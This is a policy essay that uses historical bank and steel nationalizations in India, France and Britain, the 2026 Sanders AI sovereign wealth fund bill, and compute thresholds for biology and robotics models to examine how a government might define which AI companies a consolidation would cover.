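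India's government chose banks by the size of their deposits. On July 19, 1969, it issued an ordinance taking over fourteen banks that each held at least 50 crore rupees (500 million) in deposits. The ordinance named the banks and left out foreign ones. According to a later court judgment, the fourteen held 2,632 crore rupees, about 56 percent of all deposits. The State Bank of India and its subsidiaries, which the government already controlled, held another 27 percent.

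The 50 crore threshold fell in a wide gap between the larger and smaller Indian banks. The 36 smaller banks in the next group held 296 crore between them, or about 8 crore each, so at most a handful could have been close to 50. When a threshold falls in a gap like this, few firms have a strong case that they belong on the other side.

France had nationalized its biggest deposit banks after the Second World War, and in 1981 a new Socialist-led government set out to take most of the rest. Its bill covered banks with at least one billion francs in deposits from French residents, and listed 36 that met this threshold. The opposition-controlled Sénat complained in a report that the threshold followed no logic. The bill also named two financial companies and five industrial groups without using a numerical test.

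Both banking laws measured deposits on a date that had already passed, so a bank could not avoid nationalization by reducing its deposits. India used the last Friday of June 1969, three weeks before the ordinance. France used January 2, 1981, four months before the election that brought the government to power.

### What the courts said about equal treatment

Rustom Cavasjee Cooper, a shareholder in several of the Indian banks, challenged the takeover. In *Rustom Cavasjee Cooper vs. Union of India* (1970), the Supreme Court of India struck down the whole law by ten votes to one. The majority's objection was narrower than the one people often remember, that the law singled out fourteen banks.

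The Indian constitution's guarantee of equality allows a law to treat a group differently if there is an intelligible difference between those inside the group and those outside, and if that difference has a rational connection to the law's purpose. The government argued that the fourteen banks had larger businesses, wider coverage and better-trained staff. The judges thought this explained how the banks differed from others, but not why the law's purpose required taking only them. However, they said they lacked reliable data, and expressly left open whether choosing these banks was discriminatory.

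The judges did condemn how the companies were treated afterwards. The government had taken each bank's assets, staff and name, and had also barred the remaining company from returning to banking, while every other bank could carry on and anyone could start a new one. The court called this "flagrantly hostile discrimination". An AI consolidation would avoid that flaw if it closed frontier development to everyone, but not if it stopped only the absorbed companies and their former owners from starting again.

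The court struck down the whole law because its compensation rules left out goodwill and valued buildings by methods that the court found irrelevant. Such rules would be a greater risk with an AI lab, whose chips and offices may be worth much less than the company. The judges left open whether a government may take a company with several distinct lines of business when it has a public purpose for only one of them, because they found no evidence that the banks had separate assets for other business. A government that wanted to take Google DeepMind would face a similar question.

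France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, reviewed the bank bill before it took effect. In *Décision n° 81-132 DC du 16 janvier 1982* (1982), it accepted the deposit threshold because the legislature could leave out the least important banks and deposit size had some connection with that aim. It then considered three exemptions under a test much like India's. Under that test, a difference in situation must justify different treatment, and the treatment must be compatible with the law's purpose.

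- Property-finance companies and discount houses could stay out, since they had special legal forms with features of their own.
- Foreign-owned banks had the same legal status as French ones, but the legislature could exempt them because taking them might cause difficulties abroad that would harm the law's aims.
- Banks owned mainly by cooperatives or mutual societies could not stay out. The court found nothing in their legal status, their activity or the practical effects of taking them that justified the exemption.

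The third ruling led the government to add three banks it had not wanted to take to its next bill, which brought the list to 39. Of the eleven banks with cooperative or mutual owners, only these three were above the threshold, the smallest by about 10 percent. The rapporteur, Michel Charzat, complained in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (1982) that the court had added to the list, when the legislature had never meant to take these banks.

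Parliament soon made it possible for the three banks to avoid nationalization again. *Projet de loi portant statut des sociétés coopératives de banque* (Moinet 1982) describes a second bill, which created a new legal form, the cooperative banking company. A bank could adopt this form and stay out of nationalization if cooperatives or mutual societies owned most of its capital and at least half its lending went to its members, cooperatives, public bodies or nonprofit associations. Such lending made up 52, 56 and 76 percent of the three banks' totals. The final number of banks to be nationalized went back to 36.

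The French exemption based on who owned the bank failed, and its replacement added conditions about what the bank did. American courts would not have to follow either ruling, and they usually uphold economic distinctions between companies if the legislature could have had a rational reason for them. The French reasoning is still useful for drafting because it suggests that an exemption for an AI developer should depend on the work it does, and that legal form should be supporting evidence at most.

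### What happened just outside the line

| Case | What the boundary followed | Firms just outside | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic energy, 1946 | An input (fissionable material) and an activity, with exemptions for small quantities | Research continued; firms and universities worked as contractors | Congress let in private reactors in 1954 |
| US railroads, 1917–1920 | Connection or competition with the main system, then official release | Short lines lost guaranteed income; Congress later covered deficits | The government returned the lines in 1920 |
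| British steel, 1967 | Output or capacity, turned into a list | Smaller producers competed with the state firm and bought from it | The government sold the corporation in 1988 |
| Indian banks, 1969 | Deposits, turned into a list, with foreign banks exempt | Smaller banks kept operating | The government took six more in 1980 |
| French banks, 1982 | Deposits and a list, with exemptions | Foreign and small banks kept operating | Sales to private investors began within five years |

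Deposits don't fit neatly into the first distinction. They are an input, because banks lend them out, but both governments used them mainly to measure a bank's size.

In steel, the public and private sectors overlapped from the start. The 1967 law left re-rolling companies and half of Britain's special-steel capacity in private hands, according to Tata Steel's *History of British Steel*. Re-rollers reheat and shape steel made by others, so they might buy semi-finished metal from the state corporation while competing with it for customers. Private firms also entered the industry with a cheaper method, the electric arc furnace, which melts scrap and needs no blast furnace. A Canadian company opened a plant using this method at Sheerness in 1972. In the 1980s the state corporation and private firms began merging their overlapping businesses, starting with Allied Steel and Wire, which the corporation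 set up with GKN in 1981.

Some Indian critics expected depositors to move to the banks that stayed private. A speaker in the Parliament of India (1970) answered that deposits in the nationalized banks had risen during the first months. The private banks grew too, and in 1980 the government nationalized six more of them, this time with a threshold of 200 crore rupees. The government kept the banks it had taken, but from the 1990s India's central bank licensed new private ones, and two of these, HDFC Bank and ICICI Bank, are now among the largest in the country.

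French commentators disagreed about the effects of leaving some banks private in the country's first round of nationalization. Contretemps, a left-wing review, argued that this private minority expanded quickly and gained power after 1945, which was a reason to leave nothing outside. Blin (1984), in *Rapport d'information sur le contrôle des entreprises publiques*, a critical Senate review, saw the same banks as a benefit because energetic rivals such as Crédit Commercial de France had forced the state banks to respond. Both thought the firms left outside mattered more than their size suggested. Contretemps's argument is more relevant to a consolidation meant to end a race between AI labs.

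The second round went much further. The public sector then included 135 of France's 399 registered banks and about 87 percent of deposits. Only 39 of those banks were on the government's lists (the 36 plus three it had owned since the 1940s). The other 96 came in as subsidiaries, so a short list was enough to bring in whole corporate groups. Many of the banks still outside the public sector were foreign-owned. The number of foreign-owned banks had been growing since well before 1982, and Mastin, a historian, describes further growth of foreign banking in France during the 1980s.

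### Where the comparison with AI fails

Uranium mines, railroad track and steelworks are hard to hide or move. Inspectors could count a steelworks' furnaces, and banks already had to report their deposits. Large data centers are also hard to hide or move, so a test based on compute follows the historical precedents most closely. But a model's weights and its developers' know-how are much easier to move.

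Britain's steel corporation started with 268,500 employees and kept its furnaces when any of them resigned, whereas an AI researcher who resigns takes away much of what the government was trying to acquire. The French banks had a mild form of this problem. Blin found that they struggled to hire and keep highly qualified staff, especially foreign-exchange dealers and eurobond specialists, who were scarce and in demand elsewhere.

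The atomic energy law is the closest model for a rule that closes a field to everyone, and advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium. But enriched uranium had almost no private use in 1946, so a ban on owning it put few people out of business. Chips that can train a frontier model also run hospital software, weather forecasts and film effects. A government that owned all of them would run a large part of the economy's computing.

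AI also has no equivalent of critical mass. Better bomb designs reduced the plutonium a weapon needed, though only within limits physicists understood, so the commission could exempt a small research reactor with some confidence that it would stay harmless. But an exemption for small AI training runs would cover far more capable models within a few years, as algorithms improved.

This also makes leaving some firms private more dangerous than it was in steel or banking. British planners could leave 10 percent of steelmaking in private hands because a firm with a tenth of the capacity made roughly a tenth of the steel. Suppose a private AI lab has a tenth of the compute that the government's project uses for its best model. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed every nine months and the lab keeps up with them, it can match that model after a little more than three halvings, or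 about two and a half years. It could do so sooner if someone from the project joined it.

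## What happens to cloud companies and chipmakers that also train models?

The private firms that own the data centers are the most likely to have a tenth of the project's computing, or much more. They are also the hardest to classify. Amazon, Google and Microsoft train models, rent computing to other developers, and earn a great deal from shopping, advertising and office software. Nvidia also trains models, and most competing developers buy or rent its chips.

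Building models is now more than a sideline for these companies. In July 2026 Amazon began dropping most of its Nova models to concentrate on a single frontier model, according to *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026). It released the result, Ergo, as an open-weight model at the start of December (Moore, 2026, *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model*). Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token, according to *刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了* (金, 2026). In two tests that Amazon presented, Ergo came second to the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

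Microsoft long relied on OpenAI. It built its earlier Phi models by distilling OpenAI's, and in April 2026 the two companies made Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models non-exclusive (*Microsoft strikes out on its own*). Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, now describes self-sufficiency as its long-term mission, according to Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026). In its technical report on the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) says it chose not to use text from other language models in initial training, so it can evidently do this training without distillation. In November, Microsoft AI announced seven new models (*Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*, 2026). By Microsoft's own comparison, one of them reaches 98 percent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 percent of the price.

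Nvidia is preparing a model family called Nemotron 4, which is newer than the Nemotron-4 340B on Epoch AI's list. The largest version should have at least 1 trillion parameters, according to Reuters' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026), citing The Information. In a December press release, Nvidia promised the first Nemotron 4 model for early 2027 and announced models for robots, self-driving machinery and biology.

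Google DeepMind trains its Gemini models on tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs and rents to other labs, including Anthropic. Meta trains models mainly for its own apps and makes most of its money from advertising. xAI, which did the largest known training run, has been part of SpaceX since early 2026. SpaceX also launches rockets for the Pentagon and sells satellite internet.

### Four ways to deal with a mixed company

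If the government absorbed a whole company, the project would get its model builders, chips, data and customers without having to separate the AI business from the rest. Depending on the company, it would also get a search engine, a retail business or a rocket program. This would be very expensive. Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025, which is about what the federal government collects in a year.

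Taking only the model-building unit would be much cheaper. The project would get the researchers, the weights and the training code, which is most of what it needs if the aim is to end a race. But the unit would lose the help it gets from the rest of the company. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) describes designing models and the company's Maia 200 chip together, and reports 1.4 times the performance per watt when the models run on it. Without that chip, the unit would need about 40 percent more electricity for the same work. Google DeepMind would need a contract for TPUs and for data from Google's other services, and Google would need one to use Gemini in its search engine.

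A company that lost only its AI unit would still have chips and enough money to hire a second team, so taking just the unit only works together with a ban on frontier training. It can also be hard to define that unit. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) lists Nvidia models for language, business tables, driving, biology and quantum computing. If officials took only the Nemotron language team, they would leave behind many people who know how to train large networks. xAI is an easier case because it was recently a separate company and SpaceX's rockets don't depend on it.

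Officials could instead take the computing power, either by seizing data centers or by ordering their owners to serve the project first. This would be the quickest way to get hardware, and five companies hold most of it. But the project would take capacity from the owners' other customers, and it would also have to take over the owners' spending on infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. A government that stopped investing would own aging hardware within a few years.

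The last option is to leave the company private and forbid it to train frontier models. The company stays whole, and Nvidia, for example, goes on designing chips. The project gains no staff or hardware. It only has one fewer competitor, and even that depends on how much training compute the ban allows. Lockwood reports in *MAI-1* that Microsoft trained the model underlying MAI-Thinking-1, which has 35 billion active parameters, on 30 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixteenth of the common American threshold of 10^26. Amazon could train a model of Ergo's size on 300 trillion tokens before reaching that threshold. A ban set there would probably not have stopped either company from building its current models.

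For Nvidia, a ban combined with priority orders for chips looks better than absorption, since language models are a small part of its business and the whole industry depends on the rest. Google DeepMind, however, is too strong a lab to leave outside a consolidation meant to end a race, so the government would have to absorb at least that unit of Google.

### The boundary in the Sanders bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, contains rules for choosing which companies to cover and for splitting those that also have other businesses. The government would receive half of each covered company's stock through newly issued shares. The companies would continue to compete, so the bill would not create a monopoly. In an example from American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a company with 100 shares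 issues 100 more and gives them to the Treasury.

The bill covers any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from "activities related to" one or more of these businesses:

- **AI data centers.** A site counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. A site also counts, whatever its use, if its power capacity or peak load is above 20 megawatts and its design allows for either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers.
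- **AI computing infrastructure.** This means chips, and products containing chips, that "will be used" in an AI data center or to train or deploy models at scale. Computers, networking equipment and storage all qualify.
- **AI services.** This means developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10^25 operations to train.
- **Advanced robotics.** This means researching or making machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial tasks with some independence from direct human control.

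The 20-megawatt figure is sensible for finding frontier training. Assuming each Nvidia B200 needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a 20-megawatt site can run 10,000 of them, enough to pass 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. But the physical test also covers a Bitcoin mine that submerges its machines in coolant and a landlord who rents space to other companies' servers.

The Treasury Secretary, in coordination with the Commerce Department, would adjust the compute threshold every year so that it stayed equivalent to 10^25 operations as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, the threshold would fall to about 4 × 10^24 after one year, below the 6.3 × 10^24 used for Microsoft's model. After three years it would be about 6 × 10^23, and a training run of that size would cost well under $1 million at Grok 4's cost per operation.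 The receipts test would still exclude small developers.

The bill's test counts only receipts from the four kinds of business, although Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) describes it as counting money from all sources. It is therefore narrower than the state laws' revenue tests, which would count a parent company's supermarket sales. The difference is smaller for a business that uses AI throughout, because all of its receipts may count as "related".

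### Six companies under the text

| Company | Covered? | Main open question |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes | Whether gaming cards must go to a separate company |
| Amazon | Yes | How to divide its cloud business |
| Alphabet | Yes | Whether search is an AI business |
| Memory or networking supplier | Yes, if its AI-related sales exceed $200 million | Chips whose final use is unknown; foreign suppliers |
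| Carmaker with driver assistance | Uncertain | Whether a private car has a "commercial" application |
| Independent lab with no sales | No | Whether interest on its cash counts |

**Nvidia** qualifies only through its data center chips. Graphics cards in home computers won't be used in AI data centers, so the gaming business seems to fall outside the consolidation. Nvidia would have to part with it, even though the cards share much of their design and software with the AI chips. Gaming brought in about $11 billion of Nvidia's $130 billion revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.

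**Amazon** qualifies through its data centers, and also because it sells access to Anthropic's models, so it would qualify with or without Ergo. (If Amazon trained Ergo on 30 trillion tokens, as Microsoft did with its model, the initial run took 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and almost any further training would have put it over the threshold.) Dividing the cloud business is harder. Under the bill, a large liquid-cooled site is an AI data center even if it hosts shopping websites, but an older air-cooled site with the same customers may not be, so a literal reading could split web hosting building by building.

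**Alphabet's** AI businesses include its cloud, its TPUs, Gemini and the driverless cars of its subsidiary Waymo. Gemini also writes answers at the top of Google's search results. If this makes search "related to" AI services, nearly all of Alphabet is an AI business and the government gets half of it. Otherwise, Alphabet must separate its search engine from the models it now uses.

**A memory supplier** such as Micron sells specialized memory that goes almost entirely into AI chips, and those sales are easily large enough for the definition. Its ordinary memory might end up in a laptop or a data center, and the definition's phrase "will be used" requires somebody to know which. Broadcom's networking chips raise the same problem. The definition isn't limited to American corporations, so it also seems to include SK Hynix, a South Korean company that makes much of the memory for AI chips. But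 Washington would have great difficulty making a Korean company issue shares.

A carmaker that sells delivery vans with AI lane-keeping probably makes advanced robots under this definition, because the van steers partly by itself and has a commercial use. A family car with the same system may not qualify. It is equally unclear how much of each sale counts as receipts. A company that sells 10,000 such vans at $40,000 each, with $2,000 of each price for driver assistance, would have receipts of $400 million if the whole van counts, but only $20 million if just the assistance system does. The bill doesn't define "artificial intelligence" either, so a carmaker could argue that an older system with fixed rules isn't AI.

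**A lab with no sales**, such as Safe Superintelligence on its original plan, falls outside the bill. The bill borrows a tax-code definition that counts research as a business, but the lab has no receipts from that business. The Treasury's rules on gross receipts do include interest. At 4 percent, $3 billion in cash earns $120 million a year and $6 billion earns $240 million, so a lab with more cash might be covered if that interest comes "from" its AI business. This gap is awkward even for a wealth fund, because investors valued Safe Superintelligence at about $32 billion in April 2025 and the bill would take none of that until the lab had something to sell.

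### Breadth and competition

Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) calls the range of covered companies "massive" and names Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX. Reason adds Tesla, Waymo and Dell, and objects that some of these businesses are older than the AI companies Sanders criticizes. The words "related to" could also extend the bill to companies that build data centers or utilities that sell them power.

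The sponsor's materials describe a smaller target. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office refers to "the largest" AI companies and to fewer than a dozen oligarchs. Sanders argues that AI comes from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share in the wealth and have a vote on how companies use it. But his estimate of the fund's value requires a wide boundary, because a half share worth $7 trillion implies companies worth $14 trillion, and the labs alone could hardly account for that in June 2026. The wide boundary suits the aim of sharing wealth, since so much of the money is in chips and data centers. It would be a serious mistake in a consolidation meant to end a race, because it would include Dell and a data center landlord but leave out Safe Superintelligence.

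American Action Forum raises a separate objection about competition. It points out that government directors with a common agenda would sit on the boards of rival companies, and that antitrust law generally forbids one person from serving on competitors' boards. The bill bars the fund's managers from coordinating competitors, but the group doubts that anyone could enforce this rule when every representative has the same goals. This is a fair criticism of a plan that keeps the companies separate, whereas a full consolidation would deliberately end their competition.

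Under the Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, companies would pay the tax in stock, so labs would not lose money they need to reinvest. R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* argues that they would, because the tax falls on gross receipts, but receipts only determine which companies are covered. The bill would still make it harder to raise money, because whenever a company issued more shares, even to employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a lab is worth $90 billion after the first transfer, with its private owners and the fund each holding $45 billion. It then sells new investors $10 billion of stock at a fair price. The fund's half rises to $50 billion and the new investors hold $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private owners with $40 billion, $5 billion less than before.

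Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute warns that a government can't neutrally regulate companies it partly owns (quoted in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders may challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

### Closing the exits

The bill's aggregation rule is based on section 52 of the tax code, which generally treats a parent and its subsidiaries as one employer if the parent owns more than half of each subsidiary. Under that rule, three AI firms that each take in $90 million a year would generally be counted together if one parent owned them all.

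| Ownership | Receipts that count together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated firms | $90 million each | None covered |
| One parent owns 100 percent of all three | $270 million | All three covered |
| The parent cuts its stake in one firm to 45 percent | $180 million for two, $90 million for the third | None covered |

This rule is clearer than the undefined "control" in the state laws, but a parent can get around it by selling part of one subsidiary to a friendly investor. Microsoft's 27 percent stake in OpenAI would not have linked the two companies, but a lab with no sales would lose its exemption if a cloud company owned most of it. Another borrowed rule counts a predecessor's receipts, so a company can't escape coverage by moving its business into a new corporation.

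The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require any business that buys more than a set amount of covered goods or services in a year to report the sellers' names and the sums to the tax authorities. The sponsor's summary puts the amount at $25 million, but the bill uses an inflation-adjusted tax-code figure, which is about $32 million for 2026. These reports would help a consolidation find labs that have no sales. A lab that bought $500 million of chips would appear as a buyer, but one that rented its computing might not, because the bill doesn't clearly treat rent as a purchase.

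A covered company could not escape just by putting itself under a foreign parent. The bill would still treat a foreign buyer of substantially all the company's property as American for tax purposes if the old shareholders ended up with more than half of the buyer's stock. It would do the same if the group's managers stayed mainly in the United States, along with at least a quarter of its employees, pay, assets or income. A group with substantial business in its new home country would be exempt. These rules cover corporate property, so they wouldn't affect engineers who resign and start again abroad.

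A company that underpaid would owe 60 percent of its stock instead of 50 percent. A company that failed to file the return would face a $1 million penalty, which is trivial compared with half its equity.

### Splitting a company in 90 days

Structural separation means that the covered business must be separated from everything else its owner does. Under the Sanders bill, the Federal Trade Commission would require this within 90 days of enactment or, for a company that meets the definition later, within 90 days of when it first does. The AI company could not then run, finance or enter a joint venture with any other business. It could not share officers or directors with a company outside the AI category, and no entity engaged in other business could hold it.

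The sponsor wants to split these companies so that the public owns half of the AI business and no part of the rest. Since all four categories count as AI, the split would keep chips, data centers and models together. Google DeepMind would keep its TPUs, and Microsoft's model builders would keep the Maia chip. In this respect, the Sanders boundary does less damage than taking the model-building unit alone. But the AI business would lose the advertising or software business that funded it, which is R Street's point about cross-subsidies.

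Some of the wording is too strict to take literally. If "held" includes any shareholding, an insurance company could not own Nvidia stock. A chipmaker that gives a hospital 30 days to pay an invoice is providing credit to a non-AI business. The deadline also leaves a gap, because the tax falls on the separated entity on the day the split is complete or on day 90, whichever comes first. If Alphabet had not finished the split by day 90, the government would be owed half of a company that had not yet been created.

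Axios compares distinguishing AI business from non-AI business to distinguishing online from offline business in 1998. R Street doubts that some companies could separate the two, because AI is in almost all their services. Even where the dividing line is clear, large companies have needed much longer than 90 days to split off a business.

| Separation | Announced or ordered | Completed | Months |
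|---|---|---|---|
| PayPal from eBay | September 2014 | July 2015 | 10 |
| Hewlett-Packard into two companies | October 2014 | November 2015 | 13 |
| Kyndryl from IBM | October 2020 | November 2021 | 13 |
| TikTok's American business from ByteDance | April 2024 | January 2026 | 21 |
| AT&T's local telephone companies | January 1982 | January 1984 | 24 |
| General Electric into three companies | November 2021 | April 2024 | 29 |

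Most of these companies chose to split and had strong reasons to do it efficiently. They had to prepare audited accounts for businesses that had never kept their own, divide patents, debts and contracts, and replace employees' shares. TikTok's owner had a legal deadline of 270 days, which the president extended several times. In 1933, Congress required American banks to give up their securities businesses within a year.

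Separated companies often keep buying services such as payroll and computer systems from each other for a year or two. The Sanders bill seems to allow this, because it restricts ownership, finance, directors and joint ventures but not ordinary contracts. Reason overstates the bill's restrictions when it describes a ban on shared personnel. A company could therefore complete the legal split before fully separating its operations, though 90 days would still be very short for Alphabet.

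An emergency consolidation could borrow a method from merger control, in which an independent manager runs a business while its ownership is settled. Officials could put such a manager in charge of Google DeepMind within days, order Google to keep supplying chips and data on existing terms, and spend the next year or two dividing the property. Google would still own the chips until then, so the order would also have to bar it from training a replacement for Gemini.

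## Should robotics and biology model builders be included?

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a robotics model and a gene-prediction model together, as Dotson (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model and next-generation gene prediction*. A government that absorbed the lab to get Gemini would acquire both. Many other developers work only on robots or only on biology, and the government would have to decide separately whether to include them. That decision would depend on how close their work comes to training a general-purpose model and how much harm their own models could do.

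A biology model learns from DNA, RNA or protein sequences instead of text. Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute built with Nvidia and several universities, reads DNA one letter at a time and predicts the next letter. To judge a mutation, a researcher can compare the probabilities the model gives the normal and mutated sequences. If the mutated sequence is much less probable, the mutation probably does damage. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that this works for many kinds of mutation without any training on labeled examples. Evo 2 can also design new DNA sequences by continuing an existing one, much as a chatbot continues a text.

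A robotics model takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces joint movements many times a second. Much of its training is imitation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control and software adjusts the model's weights until its movements match the person's.

Robotics and biology models run on the same chips as language models and often use the same kind of network. But a model trained only on DNA can't write a program or plan a marketing campaign, so it can't do most of the work a frontier model does.

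### The biology threshold

The general definition in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered only models that were trained on "broad data" and had at least tens of billions of parameters, according to *Legal Considerations*. Few biology models would qualify. The largest of the 40 genetic-sequence models compared in *GENEB* (2026) has 7 billion parameters. The order's temporary reporting rule therefore mattered more for biology. It covered models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" using more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

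A lower threshold makes sense because a model needs far less computing to become good at biology if it doesn't also have to learn other subjects. The order was concerned with biological weapons, and 10^26 would have missed every biology model of the time. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified only one model above the lower threshold of 10^23, the Chinese xTrimoPGLM, and more than a dozen within a factor of ten of it.

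The order is no longer in force, but the same threshold would cover several more models today. Most of the compute figures below come from Brixi and colleagues. Basecamp Research gives the figure for EDEN, its DNA model for designing therapies. The figure for the protein model ESMC comes from AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B*, a copy of the model's documentation. The figure for the smaller Evo 2 follows from its size and training data.

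| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters (2025) | Arc Institute, Nvidia and universities | 2.25 × 10^24 | Yes | 2.3% |
| EDEN, largest version (2026) | Basecamp Research | 1.95 × 10^24 | Yes | 2.0% |
| ESM3 (2024) | EvolutionaryScale, now part of Biohub | 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes | 1.1% |
| xTrimoPGLM (2023) | BioMap and Tsinghua University | 6 × 10^23 | Yes | 0.6% |
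| ESMC 6B (2026) | Biohub | 2.37 × 10^23 | Yes | 0.2% |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters (2025) | Arc Institute, Nvidia and universities | 9.4 × 10^22 | No | 0.1% |

None of these models comes near the American threshold for general-purpose models. At Grok 4's cost per operation, the larger Evo 2 would have cost about $2.3 million to train, and 10^23 FLOP would cost about $100,000. I think 10^23 FLOP is a reasonable threshold for asking for a report but a very low one for taking over an organization.

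The newest models may be smaller still. In December 2026, Nvidia and the Arc Institute released CodonFM-5B, a 5-billion-parameter model that helps design RNA medicines, according to 虎嗅网's *英伟达、谷歌，轮番祭出生物模型* (2026). By the usual formula, it would need more than 3.3 trillion tokens of training data to pass 10^23 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest protein and DNA language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021, with a plausible range of 2 to 6. If compute kept growing 3.7-fold a year from Evo 2's level, a biology model would reach 10^26 FLOP around the start of 2028. If it doubled each year, that would take until 2030. The slower rate looks more likely, since EDEN came out almost a year after Evo 2 and used slightly less compute.

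### What "primarily" leaves open

Epoch AI cites Galactica, a scientific language model trained with more than 10^23 operations, as an example of a model that a rule covering "primarily" biological models would miss. Its data included large protein and gene databases but was mostly text. A general-purpose model could train on much more biological data. Epoch points out that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically sees about 10 trillion tokens, which leaves room for all of the roughly 7 billion protein sequences in public databases. If those average 250 amino acids each, they come to about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 18 percent of the total, so the model could train on all of them and still not be "primarily" biological.

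The word also leaves unclear what officials should measure. Suppose a company trains a language model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, then trains it on DNA with 5 × 10^23 more. Biology accounts for 9 percent of the total compute but all of the last stage, which by itself is five times the threshold.

The word "sequence" is a problem too. Google's CellGemma, also released in December, predicts how human cells respond to drugs. A developer could argue that measurements of cells aren't sequence data, no matter how much compute the model used.

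### How much do biology models add to the danger?

The broadest assessment so far is the Global Risk Index, by the research organization RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Its researchers found 1,131 AI tools for biology and narrowed them to 57 leading ones in eight categories, such as protein engineering and the design of viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells). They scored each tool on its abilities that could help with misuse and on its maturity and availability, as Zakaria (2026) describes in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 tools were "red" (high concern), 15 were "amber" (needing case-by-case follow-up), and 29 needed no immediate action.

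These scores rank tools by their potential for misuse and don't measure how much more likely anyone is to succeed in making a weapon. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a 2025 report by the US National Academies, is more reassuring about present abilities. It finds that biology models are still limited in predicting how a pathogen causes disease.

The best-known laboratory result comes from phages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Researchers trained Evo models further on thousands of genomes similar to that of one well-studied phage, then had them write new ones. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports that 16 of the 285 designs tested worked, about 6 percent. The genome has only 11 genes, and the purpose was medical, since such phages might treat antibiotic-resistant infections. Still, the experiment showed that a model could design a whole working virus, and the study drew warnings when it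 came out in August 2026, according to McPhillips (2026) in *AI creates 16 new viruses from scratch, showing promise and drawing warnings*.

Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. When Brixi and colleagues tested this safeguard, Evo 2's scores did not correlate with how well proteins from human viruses function, and the proteins of this kind that it generated were close to random. But the weights are public, and Brixi and colleagues caution that further training for a specific task might get around the safeguard. Only 3 percent of biological design tools had safety measures in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*.

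General-purpose models make these tools easier to use. At an expert roundtable described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), several participants stressed that chatbots lower the knowledge barrier for many people, while others worried that specialized tools raise the limit of what skilled people can do. An agent that runs specialized tools can do both. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) finds that general-purpose agents can already choose and run some biology tools, which may reduce the expertise a user needs. For example, customers of Anthropic's Claude can use EDEN to design antibiotics by describing the problem in plain language.

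Some general-purpose models no longer need a separate tool to design proteins. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that these models had designed proteins through reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding to five targets. A consolidation that absorbed OpenAI would therefore contain an important biology model even if it included no biology companies.

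Biology models are mostly used for ordinary medicine and research. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used protein models to speed up work on vaccines and treatments, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Researchers have used Evo 2 to study genetic risk for Alzheimer's disease and harmful mutations in farm animals. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome 2 predicts how differences in DNA affect particular types of cell. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues used it to score 7 million common variants (*AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*).

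Designs from all of these models still have to be made and tested in a laboratory. Nvidia warns CodonFM's users that a high score doesn't mean a sequence can be made, is safe or works in the body, 虎嗅网 reports. An attacker would also need laboratory work, which is why Transformer recommends securing DNA synthesis, the step at which a company turns a design into physical DNA. Rules on synthesis would apply whichever model the customer had used.

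### Who builds robotics models?

Specialist firms usually start from another developer's general-purpose model. Physical Intelligence, a startup in San Francisco, built its first model in 2024 on a small open-weight model from Google and trained it on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, described a system in 2025 that combined an open-weight model of 7 billion parameters with a much smaller network for fast movements. Figure trained the system on about 500 hours of demonstrations.

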